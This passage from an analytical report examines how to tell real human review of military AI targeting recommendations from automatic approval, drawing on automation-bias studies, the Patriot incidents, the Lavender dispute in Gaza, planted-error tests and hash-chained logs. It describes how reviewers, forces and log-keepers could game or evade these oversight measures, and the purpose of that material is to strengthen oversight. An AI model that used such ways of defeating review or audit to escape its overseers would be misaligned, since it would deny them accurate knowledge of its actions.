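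Cadets and the public seemed equally likely to reject good advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 easy rounds with AI advice in the public sample, close to the total of about 1,560 that the design would produce (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9).

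Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the experiment made the advice right or wrong at random regardless of the description, and the trust would be well judged only if the description were true. If operators learn to rely on tested systems, their safety depends on the accuracy of the test reports.

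The cadets probably had an easier job than a real targeting team in one respect, because half the advice they received was wrong, which gave them good reason to stay alert. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who rejected most of the bad advice in a 12-minute survey might catch much less of it after six months with software that is right 99% of the time.

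### Letting trainees see the machine fail

If operators trust a machine because it has always worked, an instructor could let them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail.

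Participants who had seen the alarm miss faults later made fewer errors of omission and paid more attention to the process when there was no alarm. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and they made as many errors of commission as the others. They seem to have learned that the alarm could miss a fault, but not that the diagnosis could be wrong. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that a syllabus entry such as "automation failures" is too vague, and that instructors who want operators to reject wrong targets should include them in training as well as missed ones.

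Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, concluding in their review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the other results if "prevented" means eliminated, since the cadets still followed some bad advice and the trainees in the 2008 process-control experiment improved in only one respect. A force can reasonably expect training to reduce the errors it specifically covers, but not to make reviewers catch nearly everything.

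Some critics think the emphasis on operators is a mistake. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy tricks are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Patriot cases support much of this argument. No training could have given the crew the missing IFF codes, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for decades, also doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system. But the argument is less persuasive as a case against training, because the Patriot crew had a minute in which they could have waited and a reason to do so, and the Army had taught them not to. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

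### What a training file leaves out

A rule can require things that an inspector can find in a file, but these are only loosely connected to how operators perform.

| In the file | What it establishes | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and attendance | The course took place | How many errors operators catch before and after it |
| Syllabus | Instructors covered certain failures | Exercises with failures that operators have not seen |
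| Certificate | Someone met a standard on one day | An unannounced repeat some months later |
| Operators' questionnaires | They feel ready | Their decisions under a realistic workload |
| Crew roster | Every post has a certified person | How long the crew has worked together |

The Army updated the Patriot software after 2003 and prepared a unit to test it in 2005 and 2006. Hawley's team watched the preparation and found that the unit was completing its training events without meeting the performance objectives for individuals and crews, a problem that attendance records would not have shown. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. The request to release the software nevertheless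 largely did not address the human problems.

Questionnaires are especially weak evidence. Hawley notes that testers relied on them, although operators new to a system don't know what they are missing. People may also be unaware of how much a machine influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several expressed distrust. This tells a checker what participants thought of the adviser, but measuring the robot's influence would require comparing their decisions with and without its advice.

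Examiners should include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because a trainee who rejects everything would catch every error but fail to respond to a real air raid. The number of tasks, the noise and the time limits should match what operators would face on duty.

Operators lose these skills when they rarely use them. As an invented example, suppose a crew catches 80% of wrong recommendations in the week after a course, and its catch rate then falls by a tenth each month. The crew would catch about 43% after six months (0.8 × 0.9⁶) and about 23% after a year, yet a one-year certificate would remain valid throughout. A force would have to measure its own rates by retesting crews at different intervals. It could then schedule recertification before performance drops below an acceptable level. It should also retest crews when the software changes, because an update may remove the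 errors they learned to spot and introduce others they don't know about.

Staffing can undo good training as well. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and was teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But it had not made the courses much longer, and Hawley found that its personnel system still moved people out of Patriot crews before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

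### Written tests and simulator checks

People can fake examination scores, even though scores look like stronger evidence than an attendance list. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. It first identified 34 officers, and within weeks it suspected 92, about half of the base's launch crews. The pass mark was 90%, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said officers felt they had to score 100% because commanders used the results to decide promotions.

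Many of the officers could probably have passed honestly, but because of the cheating, nobody could tell from the scores whether they were competent. An outside inspector reading the base's records would have seen excellent results month after month, and these would have been most misleading on the measures commanders valued most. A force that based promotion on scores for catching AI errors would create the same temptation to cheat. Officers could share a list of which recommendations in the test were wrong, and instructors whose own careers depended on the results would have little reason to look for cheating.

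Airline pilots' proficiency checks are harder to fake. International standards require airlines to hold them twice a year, usually in a simulator. An examiner might simulate an engine failure at take-off and watch the crew control the aircraft, divide the work and run through the checklist. Knowing the correct response in advance is not enough, because the pilots have to carry it out together. The checks are also frequent enough to reveal fading skills, and a pilot who fails one cannot fly passengers until passing another.

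Armed forces could copy much of this, including the examiner who does not answer to the crew's commander. But pilots usually know that an engine failure is coming, and the instruments show them when it happens. A targeting operator has to notice an error that the screen doesn't flag and that an enemy may have designed to look convincing. Hawley also warns that simulators are weakest at reproducing the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. An examiner can make the check more realistic by varying the faults, keeping the script from the crew's instructors, and running some long sessions in which the machine makes no mistakes.

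## How can a real human decision be told from automatic approval?

Simulator checks show how operators perform in front of an examiner, but they can't settle disputes about what reviewers did on duty. The most serious such dispute is about Israel's war in Gaza.

### The Lavender dispute

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) that Israel's military was using software called Lavender to pick out suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. According to them, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B., a senior officer, described having "zero added value as a human" and spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, to confirm that the target was a man.

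Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, and people above a threshold become potential targets. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have published a legal and technical analysis of Lavender, explain that the software starts from a few confirmed militants and looks for people with similar data, but has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from.

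The alleged error rate of 10% comes from the army's own check. Abraham writes that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had correctly identified Hamas members 90% of the time. The army then approved Lavender's sweeping use. The people Lavender wrongly marked included police officers, militants' relatives, and residents who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

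The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The 20-second check could therefore catch only one kind of error. The officer would hear a woman's voice and reject the target if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but would approve the strike if he had given it to his brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that had passed to a son, a brother or some other man.

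The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

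The IDF and the officers contradict each other about what the software does. Both may be telling the truth about human review, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) compares the two accounts and asks whether anyone vetted the targets again after the software's initial assessment. If an analyst had already spent an hour on each file, B.'s 20-second check would be a last formality, like the F-16 pilot pressing the switch in Ekelhof's example. But Abraham's sources said that for suspected junior militants there was no other check on the person's identity, only a separate estimate of civilian harm.

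Abraham and Szor (2026) have since presented more testimony in *‘NAZA’*, a film based on the accounts of people who took part. The film features 24 intelligence officers, according to the website NAZA Documentary (2026). More witnesses make it less likely that one officer exaggerated. But even honest witnesses can't reconstruct from memory how long thousands of decisions took or how many targets their colleagues rejected. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

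An investigator with access would want four things:

- the approval log, with the time each officer took and the files each one opened;
- the number of rejections, and whether the strike went ahead anyway;
- the sample behind the 90% figure, case by case;
- a history of the threshold, with the name of whoever changed it.

Even duty rosters would help distinguish real review from automatic approval. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A unit that spent half an hour on each person would have needed about ninety times as much staff time, which should appear in its rosters.

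### Time per decision

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can record when a reviewer opens a file and when they approve it. A very short time can rule out a proper review. Most adults read about 80 words in 20 seconds, so an officer who approves a three-page intelligence file in that time has not read it.

A long review time proves much less than a short one, since a reviewer can open a file and leave the desk. A short review can also be legitimate, because an experienced analyst may need only three seconds to see that a supposed rocket launcher is a bus. The checker therefore has to know what the reviewer was supposed to do in that time and add up the time that everyone in the chain spent on the target.

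The variation in review times is more informative. Someone who reads the files will usually slow down when the sources conflict. If a reviewer takes 20 seconds over both a clear case and a contradictory one, the contradiction probably made no difference.

Time figures can also show whether lack of time explains the quick approvals. Sixty targets a day at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. B. may have had many other duties, but another of Abraham's sources said the reason was that junior militants were not worth an officer's time. More staff would not fix that, because the unit had chosen to accept the errors.

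### Override rate and detection rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects. It can be almost meaningless, though a force might well publish it to show that its reviewers are paying attention.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 9 good ones. Reviewer B rejects 39 recommendations at random without opening a file. One recommendation in ten is wrong, so on average about 4 of B's rejections will be right.

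| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 | about 4 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 9 | about 35 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Wrong strikes let through | 70 | about 96 |
| Detection rate | 30% | about 4% |
| Share of rejections that were right | 77% | about 10% |

Both reviewers override 3.9% of the recommendations, so the override rate does not distinguish them. But B lets through about 96 of the 100 wrong strikes that would go ahead without a reviewer.

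The override rate can also change even if the reviewer works exactly as before. If engineers cut the system's error rate from 10% to 1%, A would catch 3 of the 10 wrong recommendations and still reject about 1% of the good ones, so A's override rate would fall to about 1.3%. A newspaper might wrongly report that the officers had stopped checking.

A reviewer's rejection rate is more useful when compared with the machine's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, includes this comparison among its signs of real review. If 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer rejects 39, the reviewer catches at most 39% of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. An investigator could apply this limit to the Lavender dispute without knowing which strikes were mistakes. If 10% of the targets were wrong and the logs recorded that officers rejected 1% of all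 targets, the officers caught at most a tenth of the errors.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control but weaken it in practice. It suggests checking, among other things, the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change the outcome. The first check would distinguish A from B, since 77% of A's rejections were right, compared with about 10% of B's. The second would expose a unit in which a superior puts targets back on the list after officers reject them.

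The detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer catches, comes closest to measuring what the reviewer is there to do. Subtracting the share of good recommendations that the reviewer rejects gives a score that nobody can raise by rejecting everything. Reviewer A catches 30% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 1% of the good ones, for a score of 29 points. Reviewer B rejects about 4% of both and scores zero, as anyone who rejects at random will on average.

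To calculate a detection rate, the checker must know which recommendations were wrong. One approach is to wait for errors to surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects found after a human has reviewed a machine's work. In war, this approach would miss many errors, since investigators may never reach the site of a strike. They also learn little about the recommendations that a reviewer rejected, because no strike followed.

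A second team could instead examine a random sample of recommendations at length, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. According to Abraham, the Israeli army had already done the slow part, the detailed examination. A sample of 300 targets that was 90% accurate would contain 30 known errors. The army could have mixed those 300 files into the ordinary queue and counted how many of the 30 errors its officers caught. If they had caught none, the army would have known with 95% confidence that its check caught fewer than one error in ten.

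### Planted errors

A checker can insert known mistakes rather than wait for real ones to come to light. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes such a procedure for testing judgement in science. The examiner establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy, and introduces one known change.

To test reviewers in a targeting cell, examiners might take an old file that several analysts had verified and make a copy with one fact changed, such as who owns a phone. They would give the original to some reviewers and the altered copy to others, then record who noticed the change, what each reviewer opened and how long each took. If the reviewers given the altered copy reject it and those given the original accept it, they have responded to the evidence.

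*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. The same comparison would help a military unit learn why its reviewers miss an error. Reviewers who miss it even when asked to look for it need better training or better information. Those who find it when asked but miss it on an ordinary shift have the skill but are not using it.

The number of planted errors needed depends on how strong a claim the force wants to make. If operators catch 59 of 59, the force can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%, by the same arithmetic as for a weapon's failure rate. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% requires 299 of 299. If operators miss one error, the 5% claim requires 93 planted errors instead of 59.

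If examiners plant one error in every 100 decisions, a reviewer has to make 5,900 decisions to encounter 59 errors. Certifying a hasty reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each decision therefore takes about 33 hours, or four long shifts. Certifying a careful reviewer who spends two minutes on each takes about 197 hours, six times as long.

Few reviewers are likely to catch all 59 errors. The students in Tatasciore's experiment rejected only about 73% of the wrong recommendations, even though they knew that the adviser was often mistaken. A shorter test cannot certify anyone as reliable, but it can identify a reviewer who approves recommendations without checking them. Suppose A and B each receive 20 planted errors and must catch at least three to pass. A will pass about 96% of the time and B about 4%. At one planted error per 100 decisions and 20 seconds per decision, the test takes about 11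 hours.

All these calculations assume independent trials. Fifty-nine files that all contain the same error, the wrong phone owner, are closer to one repeated test than to 59 independent ones. A reviewer's alertness also varies, so trials from a single quiet morning do not represent a month of night shifts.

The planted errors must also be realistic. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that catching errors depends on both the overseer's ability and how detectable the errors are. An examiner can therefore raise or lower the score by choosing easier or harder errors. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of misidentified vehicles but only 20% of misattributed phones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 55%. If nine in ten of the system's real errors involve phones, the reviewer would catch only 27% of the real errors.

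Finally, reviewers must not be able to recognise the tests. If a planted file has an odd reference number, or describes a district where fighting ended months ago, the test measures whether reviewers can spot a planted file rather than how they review real ones.

Examiners could also follow a planted error through the whole organisation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes this for companies whose AI agents do much of the research. It recommends counting the planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers, and notes that no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. The method suits targeting because several people share the work. If an analyst misses 40% of errors, a lawyer 50% and a commander 70%, and each judges independently, only 14% of errors get past all three (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7). If the lawyer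 and the commander simply trust the analyst, 40% get through, even though the form carries the same three signatures.

### Fake guns in airport luggage

Airport security has used planted errors in live work for many years. Pistillo and colleagues cite the American Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which uses a method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the fake weapon, a message identifies it as a test, so nobody searches the bag for it. If the screener misses it, a message appears to point out the miss. Over time, the software calculates a detection rate for each screener. Pistillo and colleagues also mention clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

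The TSA does not publish its screeners' scores, but researchers have used such data to test whether training works on the job. In 2007, Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter reported that computer-based training that adapts to the individual improved screeners' detection of projected threats, including items that had not been part of the training. A targeting unit could collect the same kind of evidence.

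The frequency of tests matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory study published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The West Point cadets received wrong advice half the time, so their task was similar to the first condition. A reviewer of very accurate software rarely sees an error and is closer to the second.

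Planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert, because reviewers encounter errors more often. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting errors partly for this reason. However, the resulting score then measures how well a unit detects errors while it is being tested. If the force stops planting errors after certification, detection may decline without anyone noticing.

Projected images test only part of what a checkpoint does. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those trials also involved body scanners and hand searches, so the result does not measure X-ray screening alone, but it shows why a good score on projected images is not enough to judge the security of a whole airport.

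A targeting file has a similar weakness, because its information may be wrong before any reviewer sees it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If a recommendation and its supporting file draw on the same faulty phone record, they will agree, and even a diligent reviewer will probably approve the recommendation. Examiners would have to corrupt the record in a copy of the database, before the recommendation and file draw on it, to learn whether anyone checks it against an independent source.

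### Problems in a live war

The danger is that someone bombs a planted target. An airport can end its test with a message on the screen. A targeting system would similarly need to block the attack after approval, and that block can fail. Suppose 100 reviewers each receive 59 planted errors and, like A, approve 70% of them. Together they would approve 4,130 false targets. If the block fails once in 10,000 times, there is about a one in three chance that at least one planted error leads to a real attack.

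That seems far too high for a test of safety. Examiners could reduce the danger by giving the planted files coordinates on an empty military range, so that a strike approved by mistake would kill nobody, but reviewers might notice the coordinates. It would be safer to replay recorded shifts on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. This would be less realistic, because reviewers would know that nothing they did there was real, but that seems acceptable for lethal decisions. A force could still plant errors at earlier stages of live work, such as identifying vehicles in images, where several people could catch the mistake before an attack.

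Tests also take up reviewers' time. A false target shown during a rocket attack could delay a real response, so examiners would have to pause the tests at the busiest moments. The measured detection rate would then come only from calmer periods, when reviewers probably do better.

If examiners reuse the tests, reviewers will learn them and describe the planted files to each other, as the officers at Malmstrom shared answers. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real performance because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Examiners can retire old files and, after a session, ask reviewers which recommendations were planted. If the reviewers guess better than chance, their detection rate overstates their real performance. Examiners can also compare the detection rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors discovered later. A reviewer who catches 90%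 of planted errors but only 20% of real ones has mostly learned to pass the test.

Planted errors are harder to use when people disagree about the right answer. Everyone can agree that a projected image shows a gun, but people may disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the label should cover someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left it. B. said that the army at times defined operatives more broadly, and that Lavender then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. An examiner can plant a phone attributed to the wrong person because everyone agrees that this is an error, but the reviewers' response shows little about how they handle disputed cases, which may have been numerous in Gaza.

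Proportionality raises the same problem, since nobody can write an answer key for how many civilian deaths are excessive. But a checker can still test whether reviewers take expected civilian deaths into account by giving two groups the same file, with an estimate of no civilian deaths in one version and 15 in the other. If both groups approve equally often and equally fast, the estimate is not influencing the decision. This test would bear directly on the Lavender dispute. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant without weighing individual cases, while the IDF says it weighs each one.

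A measure can also become unreliable once careers depend on it. If commanders demand an override rate of at least 4%, a busy reviewer can meet the target by rejecting recommendations at random. If they require at least two minutes per decision, reviewers can let the time pass without examining the file. A target detection rate for planted errors is harder to game, but reviewers can still reach it by rejecting anything unusual, and examiners whose superiors want good results can plant easier errors. A force can reduce the incentive to game these measures by also scoring wrongful rejections and having examiners from outside the unit choose the files. It must also protect the results from tampering.

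Research offers only limited guidance on this question. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Armed forces may have run better tests in secret. If so, they could support their public assurances by describing the method and the range of results without revealing any targets.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

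Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, gives a reason to distrust the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms in fields such as criminal justice and welfare. Green argues that, as the evidence suggests, people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They accept bad advice from the algorithms, reject good advice and rarely improve the result. Green also argues that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the software.

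Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Green wrote about civilian government, but Ben Daniel (2026) makes a similar case about war in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. By the army's own count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. If officers can approve targets in seconds, Ben Daniel writes, we can learn very little from their signatures about who is being killed or why.

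Weak review is better than none if the force would use the system either way. Reviewer A prevents 30 wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations, and those strikes would go ahead without the review. But Green points out that the force might not use the system without review. If ministers or lawyers accepted it only because a human would review its recommendations, the reviewed system should be compared with the slower process it replaced. Suppose the old process produced 100 targets, of which 10 were wrong, while the new one produces 1,000 recommendations and A lets through 70 wrong strikes. With A's review, the error rate is about 7% instead of 10%, but seven times as many strikes hit the wrong target. A checker therefore needs the total number of strikes as well as the detection rate.

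Another reply is that armed forces must keep humans involved because the law of war places its duties on people, so a force could not comply simply by replacing its reviewers with a more accurate machine. That seems right, but it doesn't make a 20-second approval lawful. This legal requirement gives the force a stronger reason to find out whether its reviewers can do the job.

The most convincing reply to Green accepts that an untested promise of oversight may well legitimise a bad system, but adds that testing the oversight can produce evidence against the system. If the Israeli army had measured how often its reviewers caught wrongly marked men and found that they caught almost none, anyone in the chain of command who objected to Lavender could have cited that figure. Green's own proposal requires this kind of experiment. Testing with planted errors therefore answers the first half of the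 argument fairly well, provided that the force stops or changes the system after a bad result.

They are a weaker answer to the second half, because a good score can legitimise a system too. Suppose the army defines "operative" so broadly that it includes police officers, and reviewers catch 95% of the people Lavender marks in error. The reviewers would pass the test while approving strikes on civilians, because marking a police officer would not count as an error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the equivalent point that checking software against its specification cannot show that the specification is wrong.

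In the Lavender case, the decisions that mattered most may have been about how many people to target, rather than which individuals. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people at a lower threshold. Another officer described adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system in one day, on the officer's own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. A test of how carefully someone reviews each name would have missed both of these real human decisions.

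## What can the records of a weapon system prove?

An approval log could settle much of the argument about Lavender if investigators had reason to believe it. But the army under suspicion keeps the log, and anyone with access can quickly edit the approval times. Engineers know how to make such edits detectable. It is much harder to ensure that an entry was true when it was made, or that the army recorded every attack.

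### What to record

Suppose the operator in the farmhouse example approved the strike on the lorry after 20 seconds, and the supposed rocket launcher turned out to be a load of irrigation pipes. A useful record would hold at least this much:

| Item | Entry in this case | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | An update installed nine days earlier | Whether testers and lawyers had examined it |
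| Sensor data | The original image and the intercepted call | Whether the software gives the same answer again |
| Recommendation | "Launcher", 87% | Whether the mistake began with the machine |
| Screen | The red patch on the tube, but no pipe invoice | What the operator could have known |
| Person and actions | The operator opened one of two reports, then approved | Who decided, and what they looked at |
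| Times | Recommendation at 02:14:05, approval at 02:14:25 | How long the review took, and how old the image was |
| Orders | Permission to attack launchers until 06:00 | Whether the operator had authority to approve |

The force should keep the same record when an operator rejects a recommendation, because nobody can calculate an override or detection rate from approvals alone. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes also logging the prompts staff give a model, the rules its output triggers and the outcome of the action.

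Two bills introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026 would require the Pentagon to keep such records. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* calls for records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions "to the maximum extent practicable". The record-keeping clause in Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* has no such qualifier, and the bill also covers weapons whose AI only recommends targets. But officials would check for "secure logging" only in the review before fielding, and purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar record-keeping requirement in its draft of the 2027 defence act. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, its passage was uncertain that summer, and the House version was less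 specific.

"Decision logic" is awkward to record for a neural network, whose logic consists of millions of numbers. A practical substitute is to keep the exact software and input, so that an investigator can rerun the case, then hide the tube and see how the score changes. The force would also have to store the settings and any random numbers the software used. Otherwise the rerun might give a different score, such as 84%, that nobody could explain.

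### How a hash reveals an edit

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A recorder can use this to link the entries in a log:

1. At 02:14:05 it stores the recommendation and calculates hash A from it.
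2. At 02:14:25 it stores the approval and calculates hash B from the approval and A together.
3. At 02:14:40 it stores the weapon's release and calculates hash C from the release and B together.
4. It sends C to a third party outside the force. The third party adds the time, signs both with a private key and returns a receipt, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

Suppose an inquiry begins and an officer changes the time of the recommendation to 02:12:25 so that the review seems to have taken two minutes. Hash A no longer matches the first entry. If the officer replaces A, B stops matching, and replacing B makes C stop matching. An officer who controls the whole log can recalculate all three so that the chain looks intact, but the new C won't match the old one, which the third party still has. The chain alone therefore offers little protection against the force that owns it,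 and most of the security comes from the third party's copy.

The third party learns almost nothing from the hashes themselves. A force that carried out 10,000 attacks in a year would lodge 320 kilobytes of hashes, and nobody could reconstruct a video from them. Years later, the force could hand over a record, and a checker would recalculate its hash and compare it with the one lodged earlier.

A signed timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. If the force lodges hashes once a month, it has time to forge a record before lodging its hash. Having the recorder lodge each hash within seconds removes that opportunity. An outsider could also guess the contents of a very short entry by hashing every likely combination of time and decision until one matched. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. A force that wanted to disclose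 the orders without the sensor data would need to have hashed them separately, because a checker cannot verify a hash of the whole record from only part of it.

The force could also lodge nothing after an embarrassing attack. Or it could keep an honest log and a flattering one, lodge hashes of both, and later produce whichever log it preferred. To prevent both, the third party should accept only one chain from each console and expect a new hash every hour, even when nothing has happened, so that the force would have to explain any missing hash.

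### A treaty that relies on records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) built a treaty proposal on this idea in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. The two physicists wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Their treaty would ban autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles, but allow remotely operated weapons. The two kinds can use identical hardware, so Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to be able to prove afterwards that a person had ordered a particular attack.

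The operator's console would store the video and data shown on the screen, the commands it received, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander would each be accountable for a code that identifies them, perhaps stored in a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work. The state would keep all of this to itself. A "glass box", so named because its design would be public, would calculate a hash of the record and store it with the time of the command.

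A second glass box on the weapon would log the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console would send its hash and timestamp to the weapon's box. Their arrival would show that the two machines had been in contact, and if the command's timestamp was earlier than the time of firing, the command could have caused the shot. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes and check the boxes. If other states later suspected that a weapon had acted alone, the organisation could ask for the original record.

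The order of the timestamps shows that a person *could* have caused the shot, but not that a person did. A script could issue the command at the console just before the weapon fired at a target it had selected itself. The film of the operator's hands therefore matters, though states might find it the most intrusive part. Gubrud and Altmann also say that a thief who stole the hashes would get only "strings of gibberish". That seems slightly optimistic, because the organisation would also hold the times, which would reveal how often and at what hours each console ordered attacks.

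The idea had developed only modestly by 2024, when Altmann published *Verification Is Possible*. Consoles could send their hashes to a national server, and the treaty organisation could download them remotely between inspections. Some months after an attack, the organisation would ask for the original records. It would choose attacks at random or because they looked suspicious, such as those with an impossibly fast reaction or a swarm that would need more operators than the force could plausibly have. Before any treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure. Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, but says researchers still need to build and test the system and study how states might cheat.

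Random checks would work well for attacks that were logged. If 2% of 10,000 records lacked a genuine human command and inspectors could recognise such a record, a random sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. But an attack launched without a monitored console would not appear in the log. To detect it, inspectors would need their own list of attacks, from witnesses or wreckage, to compare with the state's records. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann therefore combine the records with inspections and national intelligence, and argue that the risk of exposure would deter cheating.

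Records are harder to preserve when a weapon destroys itself in an attack. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. The investigator would then lose the second, independent box, and nothing after the last transmission would be recorded.

### A sealed record can still be wrong

The film of the operator's hands would look the same whether or not the operator reviewed the attack carefully. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove even that a particular person gave the command. A physical key shows only that the key was used, so if a commander leaves it with the night shift, the record will show the commander authorising every attack. Their standard also requires commanders to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, but a camera cannot show whether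 they relied on one.

A sealed record can still contain entries that were false when they were made. If the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had kept perfect records, they would have included a sealed entry classifying the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. An investigator could compare that entry with the radar track if the record also held the track. But if an officer types "visual confirmation" without having looked, and nothing else in the record shows whether the officer looked, the hash proves only that the officer typed it at the time.

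The source of a record also matters. If the targeting software logs its own display of a report to the operator, the log may show the report as displayed even when a fault kept it off the screen. A separate recorder that copies the picture from the display cable avoids this problem. It needs its own clock and storage, and the software it monitors should be unable to delete or change entries. Its administrators should come from outside the unit, since administrators are best placed to switch it off.

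The proposals also differ on who could read the records. Kelly's bill would give congressional defence committees classified briefings on incidents at least twice a year. Schiff's would let Pentagon staff with the right clearance audit the technology. Under the treaty scheme, an international body would see records only on request, and Altmann does not know whether states would ever show them to the public. The family in the farmhouse might never learn what was on the screen. But if the state refused to release the record, the lodged hash would make it hard for the state to claim that no record existed.

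### Flight recorders and the EU's logging rule

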